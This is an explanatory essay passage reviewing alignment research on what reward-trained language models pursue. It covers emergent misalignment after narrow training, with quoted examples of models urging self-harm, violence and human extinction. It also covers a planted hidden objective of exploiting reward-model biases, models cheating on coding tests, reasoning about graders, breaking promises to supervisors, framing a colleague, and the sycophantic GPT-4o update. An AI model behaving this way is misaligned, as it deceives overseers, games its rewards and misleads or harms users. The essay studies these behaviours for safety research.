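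Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that learns the way the brain does, thinks the answer depends on how developers train the system. In a comment on Wentworth and Tyre's dialogue, Byrnes found Turner's arguments sensible for models trained like ChatGPT, which first learn to imitate people and then get feedback on individual actions. Byrnes did not find them convincing for brain-like AI, or for systems that can discover and use a great deal of new information.

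In a later post, *"Behaviorist" RL Reward Functions Lead to Scheming*, Byrnes argues that almost every reward function in use would eventually produce an AI that pretends to be cooperative while it looks for chances to misbehave. He expects this of future language models too, if their abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning instead of pretraining. Such a model would have fewer human habits for reward to strengthen than one that got most of its abilities by imitating people, and far more practice at finding whatever its raters reward.

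## Evidence on what trained models pursue

An AI companion that earns a thumbs up for cheering people up might have learned to pursue their happiness, to seek the thumbs up, or just to say cheerful things. These would look much the same during training. Researchers try to tell them apart by testing models in situations training didn't cover, or by changing what a model believes about its raters. So far they have mostly studied code, advice and honesty rather than happiness.

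### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs. Each answer contained a security flaw but didn't mention it. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A comparison model, trained on examples in which users said they needed insecure code for a computer security class, did not turn malicious.

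Learning to write bad code can't explain this difference, because both versions taught the model to do that. In the original examples, an assistant harms a user who trusts it, and training on them seems to have strengthened something general that fits such an assistant.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the same effect with bad advice in the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

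Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. Wang and colleagues rewarded it for answers that a grader judged inaccurate. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so they suspected that training had drawn on a concept the model already had. In its written reasoning, the trained model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

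The researchers looked for this concept inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from pretraining text. They selected 1,000 of its 2.1 million features, all of which had become more active after the bad training, and steered the model with each one. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona", activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Several of the other nine leading features involved sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice.

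On this account, GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining because it had to predict what they would say. The new training rewards wrong answers about cars, and strengthening a villain character makes those answers more likely. But villains also give bad advice about money. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar features in four open models to web documents about villainous characters and domination. Steering with a single feature made as many as 62 per cent of answers misaligned.

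*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that emergent misalignment depends on what a model learned earlier. A model's activations on a set of questions before narrow training predicted how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterward, even when the activations came from the base model.

Wentworth's hopeful case in *Alignment By Default* relied on a little feedback picking out a concept that the model had already learned in pretraining. With the coding examples, the same process picked out a concept that nobody wanted in an assistant. The examples fit "write insecure code", "be careless" and "harm the user" equally well, and the developers' intentions did not affect which of these training strengthened. Similarly, praising a model for cheering people up could strengthen the character of a loyal friend or that of a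 charming salesman, since pretraining text contains plenty of both.

A few bad examples can change a model internally before its behaviour changes. Wang and colleagues varied the proportion of incorrect answers in the training data. Mild misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad, but the toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active at 5 per cent. The companion's raters made mistakes at that same rate, though their preference for flattery is a subtler error than harmful answers.

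The size of the effect varies greatly between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training. They scored each change as a share of the largest increase possible:

shift = (rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

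A behaviour that rises from 60 to 80 per cent of answers has a shift score of 0.5. The average score was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B but only 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, perhaps because the training method left much of that model's unusual design unchanged. Ministral's results on ability tests also fell by almost seven percentage points, so some of its bad answers may reflect reduced ability rather than malice.

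On eight questions from the original study, the models trained on insecure code averaged a misalignment rate of 0.00, although they became more discriminatory. Trained models with identical rates on these questions often misbehaved in different ways, so a single villainous persona that varies only in strength can't explain all of them. Domingues and colleagues consider it unsettled whether a persona, the intent implied by the training examples, or something about the training process causes the misbehavior.

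Researchers also disagree about how easily the effect can be reversed. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all of GPT-4o's misalignment with 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked almost as well. This suggests that the helpful assistant is also a general concept that a little training can bring back. But in *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that a quick recovery in another model, Qwen2.5-14B, was largely due to a difference in answer length. Training on 40 examples of safe financial advice seemed to remove the misalignment and prevent its return, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and risky advice could misalign the model again.

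Even if the persona account is right, a persona isn't necessarily a target in Wentworth's sense. A model that talks like a villain may have no plan to bring anything about, and a cheerful assistant may have no plan to make anyone happy.

### Teaching a model what its raters like

Developers can't ask people to rate every answer during reinforcement learning, so they often train a reward model to predict people's ratings and use its scores instead. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, to aim for high scores from reward models. They invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes more highly if they contain chocolate and marking down answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They trained Haiku on made-up articles, memos and papers that presented these mistakes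 as fact, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

Haiku had read about the other five mistakes, but its later training never rewarded it for exploiting them. It still exploited them more and more as training went on, whereas a model that had learned 47 separate habits should have ignored them. Haiku also exploited mistakes it first encountered during the test. In one case, the researchers gave it several news articles, including one reporting that reward models favour blocks of computer code. When they asked about a different article, on solar panels, Haiku put part of its answer in a code block.

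Haiku was less likely to do this when the articles attributed preferences like these to other people, such as mathematicians, and did it much less when trained without the made-up documents. Its behaviour therefore depended on both a general idea of what reward models rate highly and specific beliefs about their preferences. This is the outcome Wentworth worried about, in which feedback trains a model to target the rating process.

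However, Marks and colleagues planted the beliefs and chose rewards to match them, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens by itself. They also gave Haiku examples of the behaviour to imitate before reinforcement learning. The examples turned out to be unnecessary, but they helped ensure that the model tried the behaviour and could earn a reward for it.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar result with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Training the model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones made it exploit held-out mistakes, whereas training it only to imitate high-scoring answers did not. They also found a feature that was active both when the model exploited quite different mistakes, for instance by recommending films or urging people to vote, and when it processed the documents about reward models.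 This suggests a shared internal cause, though the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects.

### Learning to cheat

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) told a model, either in its instructions or in made-up documents, how to fool the tests used in programming tasks. They then trained it on tasks from the company's real training where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. When the instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

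This resembles Betley's comparison with the computer security class. In both cases the model learned much the same behaviour, but the surrounding words changed what else it learned. How a thumbs up affects an AI companion may likewise depend on how its training presents a cheerful reply, for example as kindness or as a way to keep customers.

Attempts to repeat the cheating result have had mixed success. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, trained four open models. The models often learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In one of the worst runs, Olmo 7B, a small model, framed a colleague in 65 per cent of the tests that gave it the chance, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5 per cent of Betley's questions. In two of the four models, the documents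 about cheating increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, so some of the effect may come from the documents rather than from the reward for cheating.

Wang and colleagues found a narrower effect in a model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems. It scored zero on their main test of misalignment but became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight. A model could produce all of these results without wanting reward. As Turner argues, a model can find an unintended way to pass a test without caring about the score.

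### Models that reason about their graders

*Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, compared versions of OpenAI's o3 saved while it was learning to solve harder problems, before any safety training. Later versions reasoned more often about how someone might score or monitor them, even when the task didn't mention scoring or monitoring. Nobody designed the training to produce this behaviour, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya call metagaming, after players who use knowledge from outside a game to choose their moves.

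In alignment tests, o3 remarked that it was in such a test in 20.6 per cent of samples, up from 2 per cent. It also searched more often for the program that would score its work. Longer reasoning doesn't explain this metagaming, which rose even in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no sign of a "bad boy" persona, and successful cheating remained rare during training. The metagaming seems to be a different phenomenon from emergent misalignment.

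Written reasoning can be a poor guide to what drives a model's behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of made-up documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers code with double quotation marks and users prefer single ones. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. Each copy should use the quotation marks its grader prefers if the model follows the grader, and the other kind if it follows users.

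They measured the difference in log-odds, where p is how often a copy does what one party wants:

gap = ln(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is the rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it, and p₂ is its rate when the grader favours the opposite. A positive gap (p₁ − p₂) means the model tends to follow the grader's preference. The method usually gave the right answer for models trained to please a known party, though it did less well with a model trained to please users.

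The researchers applied the method to four saved versions of o3, using three features of coding style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional European laws. On average, o3 sided with the grader more strongly as training went on. Its choices between the other authorities changed much less, so it wasn't simply becoming more responsive to the documents.

They then tested honesty by requiring o3 to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool, even though it needed the tool to finish a programming task. According to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

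| Version of o3 | Breaks promise when grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise when grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents. The belief that honesty was rewarded changed its behaviour, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred it to finish the task.

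This is strong evidence that training with ordinary rewards can lead a model to pursue the rating process. Højmark and colleagues describe the grader, the user and the developer as "natural abstractions", Wentworth's term, because representing them is useful to any capable model. If they are right, the model already had concepts of the grader and of what users and developers want, and training could strengthen any of these.

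Training models to cheat made them more sensitive to the grader. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average shift in coding style towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In another model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

A model may also respond to its grader without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that steering Claude Fable 5 against its representation of graders changed its behaviour and reduced its reward in training, so the model had been using that representation to earn some of its reward. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, found that AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

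A model's interest in how it is scored doesn't reveal its final goal. The model might seek a grader's approval as an end in itself, to complete a task, or to avoid further training that would change it. Højmark and colleagues count all of these as reward-seeking. They also limit their claim to the kinds of task they tested, since a model might think about graders when it writes code but not when it chats.

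The versions of o3 in these experiments were also unfinished. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9 per cent of samples at the end of this stage to 2.7 per cent in the released model, and misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't tell whether the released model had better motives or had stopped writing about graders. In another test, which gives the model a reason to underperform, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent.

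*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a post on LessWrong, argues that much of the misbehaviour people see in everyday use comes from reflexes that earned rewards in training. For example, Claude Opus readily agrees that a user dislikes work that only looks successful, but keeps producing it. A model flexibly pursuing the user's approval would stop. Similarly, a companion that flattered by reflex would flatter even someone who hates it, while one that sought approval would try something else.

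One of the researchers behind the o3 experiments objected that evidence keeps growing that models adapt flexibly to graders. The post's author already accepted that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, but thought that this depends on context and doesn't explain how models behave in most everyday use. The quotation-mark experiment supports the researcher's view for coding tasks, because the models followed preferences they had only read about. It can't show how much of a model's ordinary conversation works the same way.

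### Pushing a learned reward too far

A system can also go wrong because the reward stops tracking quality. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in 2022. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they treated one large reward model's scores as the truth and trained other reward models to imitate it. They then selected answers that the imitations scored highly, or trained a model to produce such answers. The imitations' scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose and then fell, much as Goodhart's law would suggest.

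When the researchers generated many answers and kept the one with the highest imitation score, the true score roughly followed this curve:

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the original model would write, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true score starts at zero, peaks at d = α/(2β), and returns to zero at twice that distance, where selection no longer gives any net benefit. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the score peaks at d = 5 and is back to zero at d = 10. The curve describes a failure of the reward, and it would look the same whether or not the language model had any information about a grader.

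The true judge in that experiment was a model, but similar problems arise with human judgements. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) lists known results of optimising too hard against a reward model, including flattery, overly long answers, and answers that convince people without being more accurate.

Reward models also differ in which answers they score highly. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One small model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "felicity", "wonder", "bliss" and "joy". Another model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest, and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery".

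Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on the same base model tended to rank words similarly, even after allowing for how well they performed on a standard benchmark. The ratings used in training therefore aren't a pure record of human judgement, and concepts from pretraining can influence them as well as the system that learns from them. However, a high score for "joy" doesn't mean that a reward model favours whatever makes people happy, because a pleasant word is a natural answer to the question.

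The reward models also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear unusually often in answers that raters reject as unsafe. If so, the models learned to penalise words that often accompany harm, rather than the harm itself.

Some of the problem comes from the people who supply the ratings. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that people often answer questions on which they have no settled opinion and interpret the same words differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

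Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistent ratings leaned in a particular direction, whereas random errors would mostly cancel out in a large enough sample. A system can learn a predictable bias like this, and the argument from ratings depends on such patterns. Consistent ratings can still be inaccurate. Someone could reliably prefer flattery, and removing inconsistent raters would leave that person's ratings in the data.

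### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The model flattered users, and OpenAI said it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company later attributed this partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said such feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

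This is the closest real case to the imaginary companion. The users rated the answers, and some approved of answers that were probably bad for them. The usual tests and a small user trial had looked good, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. A developer who measured users' happiness by their ratings might have counted the update as a success.

It is less clear how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, and thought that together they might have made the model sycophantic. The episode also reveals little about what GPT-4o was pursuing, since it could have flattered people out of habit, without representing the thumbs-up button at all. OpenAI's main reward signal had previously limited the problem, which suggests that better feedback can prevent at least the more obvious flattery.

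### What ordinary helpfulness shows

Most conversations with AI systems don't involve sabotage or cheating, which is also evidence about what these systems pursue. Marks and colleagues attribute an objective to a model if it behaves consistently with pursuing that objective across many settings, including new ones. They note that, by that standard, chatbots have the objective of being helpful as well as any others they have learned. It would be inconsistent to infer from Haiku's behaviour in new situations that it aims to please reward models, but ignore helpful behaviour in new situations.

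Explicit metagaming also seems to be rare in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of internal OpenAI conversations with Codex, the company's coding tool, and in about 0.03 per cent of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These figures cover only reasoning that the models wrote down.

A model that seeks approval would usually be helpful as well, so the two aims are hard to tell apart. A commenter on *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* suggested that realistic tasks and complex grading may make it hard for a model to guess what the grader wants. The easiest way to earn a high reward might then be to do what users want. Training would favour helpfulness in that case, but a model that later learned more about its graders might behave differently.

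Højmark and colleagues' method could test this for happiness. One copy of a companion would read that graders reward comforting agreement and that users are happier after honest advice. The other would read the reverse. If each copy gave the kind of reply it believed made users happier, happiness would influence it more than the grader. To separate happiness from obedience, the researchers would also need cases where users ask for something the companion has good reason to believe will make them miserable.
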